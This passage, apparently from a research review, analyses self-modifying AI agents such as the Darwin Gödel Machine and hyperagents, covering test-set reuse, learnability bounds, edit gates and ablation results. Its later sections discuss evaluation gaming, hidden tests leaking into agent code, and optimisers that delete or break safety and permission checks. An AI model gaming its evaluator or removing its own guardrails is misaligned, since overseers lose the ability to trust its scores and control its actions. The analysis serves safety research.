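A program of 10,000 bits is a script of about 1,250 characters. The 347,000 tasks are sufficient but not necessary, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which every program makes its own separate errors. In practice, many programs behave alike, and many texts are not programs. Far fewer tasks may therefore be enough, but this argument does not prove it.

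The error bound of 0.20 for 80 agents also requires that nobody design later agents after seeing the scores of earlier ones, a condition that self-modification loops usually break. Suppose the tasks have yes-or-no answers and 79 agents answer at random. The optimiser receives their overall scores and builds an 80th agent that takes a majority vote among them, after reversing the answers of every agent that scored below half. With those answers reversed, each voter is right on about 54% of the 100 test tasks, and the majority is right on about 76%. On new tasks the vote is no better than a coin toss, so the test score overstates its accuracy by about 0.26. The optimiser exceeded the bound using only the 79 scores, without seeing a test question or being able to edit the scoring code.

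*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to the same problem in Kaggle's data-analysis competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a hidden test set. When the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused set, they often find significant overfitting to the first. A sequel, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives an algorithm that can check many adaptively chosen candidates against one test set while provably avoiding such overfitting. The algorithm builds on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of an analysis.

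The same work shows that limits on description length can also give valid guarantees. In a self-modification loop, one could apply this idea by limiting the feedback. Suppose the optimiser receives no information about the test tasks except whether each agent passed or failed overall. The 80th agent can then depend on the tasks only through 79 pass-or-fail results, so an optimiser whose random choices do not depend on the tasks can reach fewer than 2⁸⁰ agents in all. With N = 2⁸⁰, about 3,000 tasks suffice for an error of 0.10, however long the programs are. If the optimiser receives scores rounded to whole percentages, the number rises to about 18,400. Detailed logs, like those hyperagents read, would raise it much further if they came from the same tasks used to judge the agents.

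Testing is much easier once the agent has stopped changing. If a developer tests one finished agent on 100 fresh tasks that nobody used to build or choose it, then N is 1 and the error is at most about 0.14 with 95% probability. This bound holds whether the agent came from a menu of 60 or from the space of all programs. *HarnessBank* (2026) uses this design, scoring the selected winner once on held-out tasks so that the many earlier comparisons cannot inflate the result. Hu and Tang tried a small version on their own loops, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but an individual estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, about as much as a typical gain.

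The estimate applies only to that version of the agent, and only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. If the developer dislikes the result, returns to the loop and uses the same tasks to judge the next winner, those tasks are no longer fresh.

### Testing every edit

If developers retest an agent after every edit, and each test has a 5% chance of accepting a bad edit, errors will accumulate over a long run. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, sets an error budget d for the whole run. The k-th test may wrongly accept an edit with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ must sum to at most d. The chance that the agent ever wrongly accepts an edit is then at most d, even if each proposal depends on earlier results.

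Each test must remain valid given everything that happened before it, and the simplest way to ensure this is to use fresh tasks every time. Suppose test k uses significance level αₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so that the levels sum to 0.05 over infinitely many tests, and the gate accepts an edit if it scores at least 10 points higher than its parent on the same tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first test then needs about 740 tasks, the 80th needs about 2,350, and all 80 together need about 158,000. More refined tests need fewer tasks, but they still require fresh ones for as long as testing continues.

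*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies such a budget to an agent that adjusts three settings of its own scaffold, and adds a correction for edits that change the tasks the agent later encounters. The paper states that it does not prove the combined system safe.

The alternative is to tolerate some bad edits. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted edits that do serious harm. They tested several gates, or rules for accepting edits, for 30 rounds on six combinations of model and benchmark, reusing 200 validation examples. One was a greedy gate, which accepts any edit that scores higher. On average, 45.59% of the edits it accepted were no improvement on separate test examples, compared with 2.78% for their own gate. Of the two gates that used a budget for the whole run,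 one never accepted an edit and the other accepted three across all its runs.

The final results differ much less than these percentages do. Averaged over the six combinations, the greedy gate gained 23.6 points and the new gate 24.8. The test set had only 300 examples, so some edits counted as no improvement may have been small gains. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured 2.78%. With the experiment's settings, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted edits lose 10 points or more. It also assumes, in effect, that reusing tasks makes such an edit look better by no more than 2 points, an allowance that Gao and colleagues do not estimate from data.

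### A theorem about when learning remains possible

A self-modifying agent also has to learn from examples, and its edits can affect whether it still can. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, later revised as *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give an exact condition for when it keeps this ability.

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of predictors it can choose from. The learner picks the predictor that makes the fewest errors on its training examples. The capacity of a class, or VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of rules "answer yes if x is at least k", with one rule for each number k, has a capacity of 1. These rules can give either answer on a single input, but on two different inputs, none of them answers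 yes to the smaller and no to the larger.

Capacity matters because a class that can produce every pattern on the training inputs can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next input. Producing all 2ᵏ patterns on k inputs takes at least 2ᵏ predictors, so a list of N predictors has capacity at most log₂ N. The menu of 60 agents therefore has capacity at most 5, if each agent answers yes or no, and the set of all 10,000-bit programs has capacity at most 10,000.

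Wang and colleagues study an agent that can edit its hypothesis class, its architecture, its training algorithm, the machine it runs on and the rule that chooses its edits. It makes an edit if it can prove that the edit will immediately increase utility, a short-sighted version of the Gödel machine's rule. The policy-reachable family is the set of hypothesis classes the agent could reach through a series of such edits, and the envelope is the set of all predictors in those classes. They prove that self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if the envelope has finite capacity. "Distribution-free" means that, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the data are like.

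If the envelope has finite capacity K, then with high probability the training error and true error of every predictor in it differ by at most about

c × √((K + ln(1/d)) / m)

where m is now the number of training examples and c is a constant. This holds for all the predictors at once, so the number and order of the edits do not matter. It is the earlier formula with capacity in place of ln N.

If the capacity is infinite, then for any m there are 2m inputs on which the envelope can produce every pattern. Suppose we set the correct answer for each by a coin flip. After m examples, the learner has no information about at least half of these inputs and gets about half of those wrong, so its overall error averages at least a quarter. Some predictor in the envelope makes no errors, but the learner can't identify it. This holds for every m, so no fixed number of examples is always enough.

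The revised theorem corrects the first version, which required only that every reachable class have capacity below a common limit. Suppose each edit replaces the agent with one fixed program. Each class then has one member and capacity 0, but if the edits can reach every program, nothing limits the agent's choice among them. The original proof avoided this problem by assuming an envelope, a single family of limited capacity that contains every class. The revised version states this assumption explicitly, because limiting each class separately does not guarantee it.

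Most other kinds of edit reduce to the same condition. A new architecture matters only because it changes which predictors are available, and a better training algorithm cannot restore the guarantee once capacity is infinite. Switching to a different general-purpose computer has no effect, but switching to a machine with fixed memory can break even the capacity-1 rules above, because such a machine cannot store an arbitrarily large k.

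This formally defines a design space as bounded if all its agents together have finite capacity, and unbounded otherwise. Finite capacity is enough for the theorem but not for a useful test. For example, a limit of ten billion bits would not help someone with 1,000 tasks.

The "tension" in the original title is that an edit can raise utility immediately and still undermine later learning. To prove that this can happen, the first version uses a utility function that rewards both a good fit to the data and capacity itself, so the agent keeps enlarging its class. Few designers would choose to reward capacity itself, but the boundary does not depend on that reward, since any rule that lets capacity grow without limit can cross it.

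### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for staying within the boundary. The designers first choose a family of predictors with capacity at most K(m), a cap that may depend on the amount of training data. They then choose a margin τ and work out ε, the largest error that a score on the validation data is likely to have for any predictor in the family. The agent may make an edit only if it passes both of these gates:

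1. Validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. Every predictor in the new class belongs to the capped family.

With high probability, every accepted edit reduces true error by at least τ. The proof is that the new predictor's true error is at most its validation error plus ε. That is at most the old validation error minus (ε + τ), which is at most the old true error minus τ. This also limits the number of accepted edits. If the agent starts with an error of 0.50, no predictor in the family has an error below 0.10, and τ is 0.02, it can make at most 20 such edits.

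The same validation data can be used to test any number of edits, even if the agent designs each one after seeing the earlier results, because ε covers everything in the family. The designers must fix the family and the thresholds before they look at the data. The rule also fails if the agent can rewrite it freely, so the revised version requires that the gates either cannot change or can change only in ways that preserve the cap.

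The first version claimed that the final predictor would be nearly as good as the best in the whole capped family. The revised version claims only that it will be nearly as good as the best in the class the agent has reached, so the agent may get stuck with a poor predictor.

The rule rejects many real improvements. For a menu of 60 agents and 1,000 validation tasks, the finite-class formula gives ε = 0.062, so an edit must gain more than 12 points to pass, even with τ at zero. If the menu is all programs of 10,000 bits, ε is 1.86, and no edit could pass because error rates only range from 0 to 1.

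The first version includes two experiments on artificial data, which the revised version leaves out. In one, a learner fits yes-or-no labels with polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. Accepting every capacity increase that does not raise training error leads to a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule. The other experiment keeps the hypothesis class fixed and stops training once the step sizes add up to 2.5, which takes about 250 steps at the initial rate. Stopping then leaves a smaller gap between training and test error than training for 50,000 steps.

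Both results are familiar overfitting, and the polynomial experiment is weak evidence for the capacity cap itself. The cap was 31, which a polynomial in one variable exceeds only when its degree is above 30, so the validation margin may explain the whole difference. The experiment also set the constant c in the error bound to 0.10. With c = 1, ε would have been about 0.75 and the rule would have rejected everything.

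### What this means for agents that edit code

The theorem is about the worst case. When its condition fails, no single number of examples is enough for every possible distribution of data, but the agent may still learn well from the data it actually meets. Large neural networks, for example, often generalise from far fewer labelled examples than the worst case would require. A standard capacity bound for a common type of network grows as W ln W, where W is the number of weights. For a billion weights, W ln W is about twenty billion, which would call for at least billions of labelled examples.

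In the first version, Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized network may generalise, but an agent that expands its capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk that nothing in its training will offset. Their theorem does not prove this, but the claim is plausible, and Hu and Tang's inflated scores show that errors build up when a loop reuses its test items. Wang and colleagues' evidence is the polynomial experiment, while the data-science agents kept improving on held-out problems as their code changed. In the revised version, Wang and colleagues accept that deep networks do better than worst-case bounds.

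If an agent can write any Python program, of any length, the envelope has infinite capacity. No fixed set of tasks can then guarantee in advance that scores will be accurate for every future version the agent might write. This does not make the agent unsafe or mean that it will stop improving.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* extends the argument to safety, listing human feedback, written principles and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) among the corrective signals that may stop generalising. The theorem supports this only if somebody can score safety on each example and the examples resemble later use. An agent that edits itself in live use may change which situations it meets, which would also violate the assumption of a fixed distribution.

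Designers can compute a cap for code-editing agents by counting the bits needed to specify the edits. The foundation model adds no bits if its weights were fixed before anyone drew the test tasks, and the starting program adds none either. With 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 0.10, the formula gives a cap of about 12 million agents. That is enough for a very large number of preset combinations of prompts, tools and settings, but only three characters of free text. If the agent may instead rewrite 27 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the sufficient number of tasks rises to about 15 trillion.

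Designers can also do without a fixed limit on length by charging each edit for its own. If a self-delimiting code describes an edit in L bits, the designers can give it a share 2⁻ᴸ of the failure probability, and the error is then at most

√((L ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2m)).

Testing a 200-bit edit, about 25 characters, to within an error of 0.10 takes roughly 7,100 tasks, even though the design space is unbounded. A language model whose weights were fixed beforehand could supply the code for describing edits, with shorter descriptions for patches to which it assigns higher probability. This may be the most promising way to get useful error bounds for real patches, although the guarantee still weakens as edits accumulate.

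Wang and colleagues suggest looser measures for practical use, which are to track the number of functions in a tool-using agent's library, or the number of documents in a retrieval system, and let the cap grow with the square root of the amount of training data. Counting functions does not by itself limit capacity, because a single function can run any code the agent passes to it. Designers also cannot just add up separate limits for the tools, memory and control code, since a small change in one may greatly extend what another can do. Wang and colleagues consider finding a capacity measure that still holds for such combinations an open problem. Until it is solved, a cap on a code-editing agent is reliable only if, like the menu of 60, it covers everything the agent can store or fetch.

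## Experiments on how much of itself an agent can edit

The researchers who built the best-known self-modifying agents chose which parts of the system an agent could edit. They mostly let it write any program in those parts, and did not cap its capacity. Their experiments give some idea of what each extra editable part adds, and of how far an agent gets in an unlimited design space.

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed optimiser writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) starts with a program that improves other programs and applies that program to its own code. Gödel Agent is a single program that solves tasks and rewrites its own logic. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents that edit themselves. The hyperagent system built on it (DGM-H) makes the whole optimiser editable,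 and in one variant the agents can also rewrite the selection rule.

The table's entries for ADAS, STOP and Gödel Agent are based on short accounts in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026). "Not described" means that neither account covers the point.

| System | Task code | Optimiser | Selection rule | Evaluator | Model weights |
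|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Yes | No | Not described | Not described | No |
| STOP | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described | No |
| Gödel Agent | Yes | Partly | Keeps no archive | Not described | No |
| DGM | Yes | Yes, except the diagnosis step | No | No | No |
| DGM-H | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DGM-H, editable selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All six systems work on the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the foundation model. A few systems change both. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) cites one, SIA, whose developers report that updating the scaffold and weights together works better than updating the scaffold alone.

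### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM runs much the same loop as the small coding agent described earlier, but its first agent has a cruder file tool that can only show or overwrite a whole file. A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A full run produces one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

The selection rule is the same as the one described earlier for hyperagents, except that it compares each score with a fixed 0.5 instead of the mean of the top three. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if neither has working children. Once the 50% agent has ten working children, its chances fall slightly below those of the 20% agent that still has none. Lower-scoring agents can therefore become parents too, and the ancestors of the best agent in one run include two that scored worse than their own parents.

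A separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what the parent should change. It receives a human-written prompt with the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted and the test results. It then describes one improvement as a software issue, which the parent implements. The DGM cannot edit this diagnosis step.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, the diagnosis prompt also contains the hidden tests for the failed task. The agent never sees those tests while it works on the task, and the evaluation boundary prevents it from editing them, but information about them still reaches its code through o1's advice. The prompt asks for improvements that are not specific to any one problem. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no agent that had memorised particular tests, though a side experiment on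 false claims by agents did produce a case of evaluation gaming. Inspection by hand works best against crude cheating, such as a stored answer. A feature that looked general but happened to suit the way these projects write their tests would be much harder to recognise.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, performance rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. It rose 24.0 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on 50 tasks from the small part of Polyglot used for selection. A larger gain on those tasks is expected when the highest scorer of many wins partly by luck. The SWE-bench tasks also guided the search, so the 50.0% may be similarly overstated.

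Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents on other benchmarks and with other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, which is good evidence that it had learned something general. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the SWE-bench run, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% and the original scored 19.0%.

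The results on Polyglot are less encouraging. The DGM's original run on this benchmark used o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the starting agent solved 32.0% of the benchmark and the evolved agent 33.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but so small a difference could easily be chance. The starting agent's 32.0% is also higher than the 30.7% that the agent reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. On this benchmark, replacing the model, the one component the agent could not edit, improved the score slightly more than all the agent's edits to its other components.

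The agents made ordinary engineering edits. They gave themselves tools to view a range of lines and replace a chosen piece of text, retried when a patch came out empty, summarised long conversations, and generated several patches so that another model could choose the best. How an agent implemented an idea mattered as much as the idea. Li and colleagues point to two agents that both tried to make file editing more precise; one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

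Many self-modifications also destroyed the agent's ability to edit code, which it needed to modify itself again. Only 51.3% of the agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit a codebase, and the outer program discarded the rest. An agent that edited itself in live use, with no archive to fall back on, would have had to recover from such an edit or stop modifying itself.

### How much came from self-modification

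To measure what self-modification contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the DGM with one feature changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent edits all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

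When the starting agent remained the optimiser throughout, the agents still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when the optimiser could also improve. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on a better optimiser. Removing the archive reduced performance more than fixing the optimiser did, because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent.

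Some of the full DGM's advantage may also come from higher spending. All versions had 80 rounds, but on SWE-bench the full system cost about $22,000 in model use, while the version with a permanent optimiser and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run per version. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly stable.

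### Making the whole optimiser editable

Practice at coding makes the DGM a better optimiser, but this might not hold for other tasks. As Zhang and colleagues note in the hyperagents paper, an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. The diagnosis prompt is also specific to coding, so somebody has to rewrite it for every new kind of task.

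Hyperagents have no separate diagnosis step. The first optimiser's only instruction is to modify any part of the code at a given location, so it has to work out what went wrong and what to change. Its successors can rewrite that process.

Zhang and colleagues first repeated the DGM's Polyglot experiment with the same models and number of rounds. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain of 18.3 points compared with the DGM's 16.5. The two systems started slightly differently, since the hyperagents' file tool could already replace a chosen piece of text. Even so, removing the hand-written coding advice apparently did little harm to performance.

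Another experiment gave hyperagents two unrelated tasks at once for 100 rounds. One was to read a machine-learning paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write a reward function, the code that awards points to a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The hyperagents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. A robot that jumps does better at this than one that stands tall. The selection rule used the average of the scores on the two tasks.

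The table gives the median of five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM with a diagnosis prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM with its coding prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-H with a fixed optimiser | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
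| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review partly because it did not give its answers in a form the scorer could read. Zhang and colleagues say the score does not mean the underlying model had no ability to judge papers. Guessing on a yes-or-no task would score about 0.5, so an agent that scores zero is almost certainly still failing on format. In the three versions with a median of 0.0, at least three of the five runs ended with a score of zero. The gap between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore largely reflects whether a run solved the formatting problem.

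The hand-made reviewer is a better comparison because it answers in the right format. The median hyperagent run judged 8 more papers correctly out of 100 than it did, and the worst run judged 4 fewer. In the robot task, the hand-made reward function rewards height, so the robot learns to stand tall. Most of the hyperagents' reward functions made it jump.

With only five runs, the intervals span the worst to the best result. Zhang and colleagues computed them by resampling the five runs and taking the median each time. The worst run makes up at least three of the five draws, and so sets the median, in about 6% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The intervals therefore show that every DGM-H run beat every run of the versions with a coding prompt, a fixed optimiser or no archive, on both tasks. The advantage over the DGM with a rewritten prompt is smaller,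 and Zhang and colleagues did not find it statistically significant.

So an editable optimiser can apparently replace a person who adapts the optimiser to each task, at least on these two tasks, but the results do not establish that it does better. As with the DGM, the comparison holds the number of rounds constant but not the amount of computation, because an evolved agent can call its model more often within a round. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one 100-round run uses about 84 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

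The hyperagents' changes to their optimisers give some idea of what improved. They built a log of scores across generations and a function that compares recent averages with earlier ones. They also kept notes, one of which recorded that the agents of generation 55 had been too harsh on papers and that a later correction had gone too far, so that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right. Other hyperagents wrote code to detect when one answer dominated. One agent had been accepting 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy, and its accuracy rose to 63% after the correction.

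A human engineer would recognise all this as sensible practice. It also makes the notes that agents write for their successors part of the optimiser. Anyone auditing such a system has to read the notes as well as the code, because a wrong conclusion in the notes can misdirect many later edits.

### Measuring the optimiser separately

The transfer test described at the start of this report, in which evolved hyperagents moved to grading Olympiad mathematics, used a measure that Zhang and colleagues call improvement@k, or imp@k. They take an optimiser and a starting agent, keep the optimiser fixed, and let it produce up to k new agents from the starting agent and its descendants. They choose the new agent with the best score on a validation set and compare it with the starting agent on separate test tasks:

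imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 successors scores 0.45, then imp@50 is 0.25. The optimiser has to stay fixed during the test. If it improved, the result would mix its skill at improving other agents with its skill at improving itself. The measure treats gains of the same size as equal, although raising a score from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than raising it from 0.0 to 0.1.

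The transfer test used k = 50. To choose which hyperagent to transfer from each earlier run, Zhang and colleagues looked at its descendants. They took the difference between each descendant's score and the agent's own, multiplied it by 0.6 for every generation between them, and averaged the results. An agent with a score of 0.50, two children at 0.60 and 0.55 and a grandchild at 0.70 would get

(0.6 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.20) / 3 = 0.054.

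An evolved hyperagent is the starting agent plus a chain of edits. Zhang and colleagues transferred only the optimiser by deleting every edit to the task-solving code, and transferred only the task-solving code by deleting every edit to the optimiser. The results of the individual runs are more informative than the medians.

| What they transferred | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Median |
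|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task-solving code only | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Optimiser only | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Whole agent | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.630 |

The evolved optimiser did well in every run, while the evolved task-solving code did well in only one. Agents from the DGM with the rewritten prompt had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task, although they had done respectably on the tasks someone had customised them for. These results are the best evidence in either paper that self-modification can produce an optimiser whose skill transfers beyond the tasks on which it evolved.

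There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The selection method favours agents with unusually successful descendants, so the test measures one of the most promising optimisers from each run rather than a typical one. Some of the gain also probably comes from fixing the answer format, as noted earlier, so a cleaner test would start all four conditions from an agent that already answers in the right format.

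The advantage also looks smaller in a longer experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran full hyperagents on maths grading for 200 rounds, this time with editable optimisers. Those that began from a transferred agent reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for those that began from the original starting agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evolved optimisers mainly saved time, since agents without them eventually did almost as well. The 0.640 is also hardly better than the 0.630 that a fixed transferred optimiser reached after only 50 rounds, so 150 further rounds with an editable optimiser appear to have added very little.

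Zhang and colleagues also gave a transferred optimiser a strong existing grader made by hand, and the further gain was modest. The original grader scored 0.670, and the best version after 200 rounds scored 0.700. On the full set of problems, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was much better at recognising nearly correct and partly correct solutions but 6 points worse at recognising fully correct ones, a loss that an evaluator would miss by looking only at the average.

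### Letting agents choose the parents

In one preliminary experiment, the hyperagents could also edit the selection rule, which initially picked parents at random. Each round used the most recent agent's version of the rule to pick parents, so a single edit could redirect the whole search until a later agent changed the rule again.

In all five runs the agents soon replaced random choice with versions of a standard method called upper confidence bound selection. This adds a bonus to the score of any agent that has had few chances. The bonus in their code was proportional to

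√(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the total number of children so far and n is the number belonging to the agent in question. With 20 children in all, an agent with none gets a bonus of 1.74 and an agent with eight gets 0.58, each multiplied by a weight that the code sets. Later versions added rewards for diversity and recent success, and some increased the exploration weight by 40% when the scores stopped varying.

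| Selection rule | Average score on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Hand-made | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the range for the hand-made rule contains the whole range for random choice. The order of the medians suggests that the agents' rules improved on random choice but didn't match the hand-made rule. Zhang and colleagues think complexity and sensitivity hurt the performance of the self-written rules. The experiment shows that agents can rewrite this part of the loop without the search collapsing, at least over runs of this length, but it provides no evidence that doing so helps when a good rule is already available.

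The selection rule is especially important for safety because it decides which agents have descendants. Agents that can edit it might favour a lineage for reasons unrelated to merit, and the evaluator's scores would still be accurate. Zhang and colleagues do not report that this happened.

### What "unbounded" means in practice

Agents in the DGM and DGM-H can write any Python program, so the edits open to them are "unbounded". The experiments were much more limited, because the foundation model, tasks, number of rounds and evaluator were all fixed. A run of 100 rounds produces at most a few hundred agents.

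Each run produced few enough agents to test individually, and the outer program tested each one before it could become a parent. Researchers could also read every edit afterwards. In short experiments, then, researchers can still review everything that happened, even though an unbounded design space makes it impossible to approve every possible change in advance.

The agents' ideas were also mostly familiar. In hindsight, a designer could have put most of them on a fixed list: finer file editing, retries, checklists, a score log, a memory file. But the list would have had to name particular implementations, and much would have depended on which ones, since the two versions of the same editing feature scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The experiments do not settle how much the open-ended space contributed, because Zhang and colleagues compared different optimisers, archives and selection rules but did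 not compare free editing with choosing from a fixed list.

The evidence is clearer on whether the improvement continues. Zhang and colleagues report that in their settings it levels off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause, and propose letting tasks and evaluators change along with the agents. That would move the evaluation boundary, which creates other problems.

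Other explanations are at least as plausible. A frozen model limits what any scaffold can do with it, as the DGM paper acknowledges and the Polyglot result with a different model illustrates. Scores on paper review are also limited because human reviewers disagree, so no agent could predict all their decisions. These causes would need different remedies, and the published runs do not distinguish between them. The runs also used models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model might level off at a higher score or after more rounds.

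Both papers nevertheless describe large ambitions. The abstract of the DGM paper ends with a path that "unfolds into endless innovation", and the hyperagents paper presents its design as a possible route to self-accelerating progress on any computable task. In the body of the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues are more careful, stating that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, which they call a long-term motivation. That caution seems right, because showing acceleration would require measuring imp@50 for optimisers from several stages of the same run and finding that it rose by a larger amount each time. The transfer test compares the starting optimiser with only one later optimiser from each run, which is enough to show that optimisers improved but not that the improvement was self-accelerating.

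Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all the work improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, usually with an automatic score and people who audit the outcome. Loops that produce, check and apply their own changes without human review are rare in every category. The survey also found that improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger. Progress is most convincing where a proof checker or test suite can reject a bad answer, and least convincing where a model judges its own work. Earlier research had found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Most newer systems rely on an external signal.

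*MetaRSI / RSI2* gives similar figures for a smaller group. Of 45 systems, 69% improve against a machine-checkable target, such as a test suite or an answer key, and the optimiser is almost always a fixed program. Hyperagents are therefore unusual in having an editable optimiser, though like most systems they depend on an evaluator they cannot edit.

The survey by Chen and colleagues shows that claims of open-ended improvement are currently much stronger than the published evidence for them, but it does not prove that endless improvement is impossible. Chen and colleagues describe their collection as a sample, which one person classified with the help of automatic rules. Three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test them. The survey also leaves out unpublished work inside companies.

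Zhang and colleagues name the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Live-SWE-agent and Group-Evolving Agents as successors to the DGM, and say that systems in this line still get better at improving themselves mainly within coding. Independent confirmation of the DGM's results is harder to find. Li and colleagues judged the DGM the closest match to their four criteria for an AI system that redesigns itself, but they relied on the published numbers and did not rerun it. They released a smaller protocol that others could run, but reported no results from it. The hyperagents' similar score on Polyglot is some reassurance, although Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both the DGM and hyperagents papers.

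The experiments may not be exactly repeatable for long, because they rely on closed models that their owners can change or withdraw, and whose answers vary from one call to the next. Zhang and colleagues have released the hyperagents' code, prompts, logs and evolved agents, so other researchers can at least rescore the finished agents on new tasks. That would cost far less than a full run, and would show how much of the improvement carries over to tasks outside the benchmarks used to evolve the agents.

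## Experiments on evaluator gaming and loss of safety behaviour

The DGM and the hyperagents improved at the tasks their evaluators scored. None of those tasks tested safety, so the gains are no evidence that the agents stayed safe while they edited themselves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that in any agent that can redesign itself, the optimiser can also change the guardrails and permission checks inside the agent. They call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse" because the same program makes the changes and undergoes them.

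### How a loop can lose a safety check

An agent can lose a safety check even if no part of the system is designed to make it less safe. Suppose a check stops a coding agent from touching files outside its project. The check occasionally blocks a harmless action too, so the agent solves 40% of the test tasks with it and 44% without it. An optimiser that reads the logs may delete the check because it looks like a bug, or break it while tidying the file.

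If the hyperagents' selection rule then chooses between the two versions when neither has children, and compares their scores with 0.42, it picks the version without the check 55% of the time. If each generation replaced the last and the same odds applied ten times, an evenly split population would end with about 88% lacking the check. The real rule would work more slowly, because it discounts agents that already have many children and old agents stay in the archive.

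A safety check can also disappear even if it doesn't reduce the agent's performance. If each edit has a 2% chance of breaking the check and no edit repairs it, the check survives 50 edits with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 2% is hypothetical, but accidental damage is common in practice, and many DGM agents lost the ability to edit code. The outer program tests for that ability but not for missing safety checks.

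Selection protects a check if the evaluator contains enough tasks that an agent fails without it. So the argument applies to safeguards that an agent can edit and can lose without lowering its score. The DGM's sandbox and time limits are outside the code that its agents can edit, so selection cannot remove them. The DGM's developers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it produced, although its coding benchmarks would not have penalised the loss of a safeguard.

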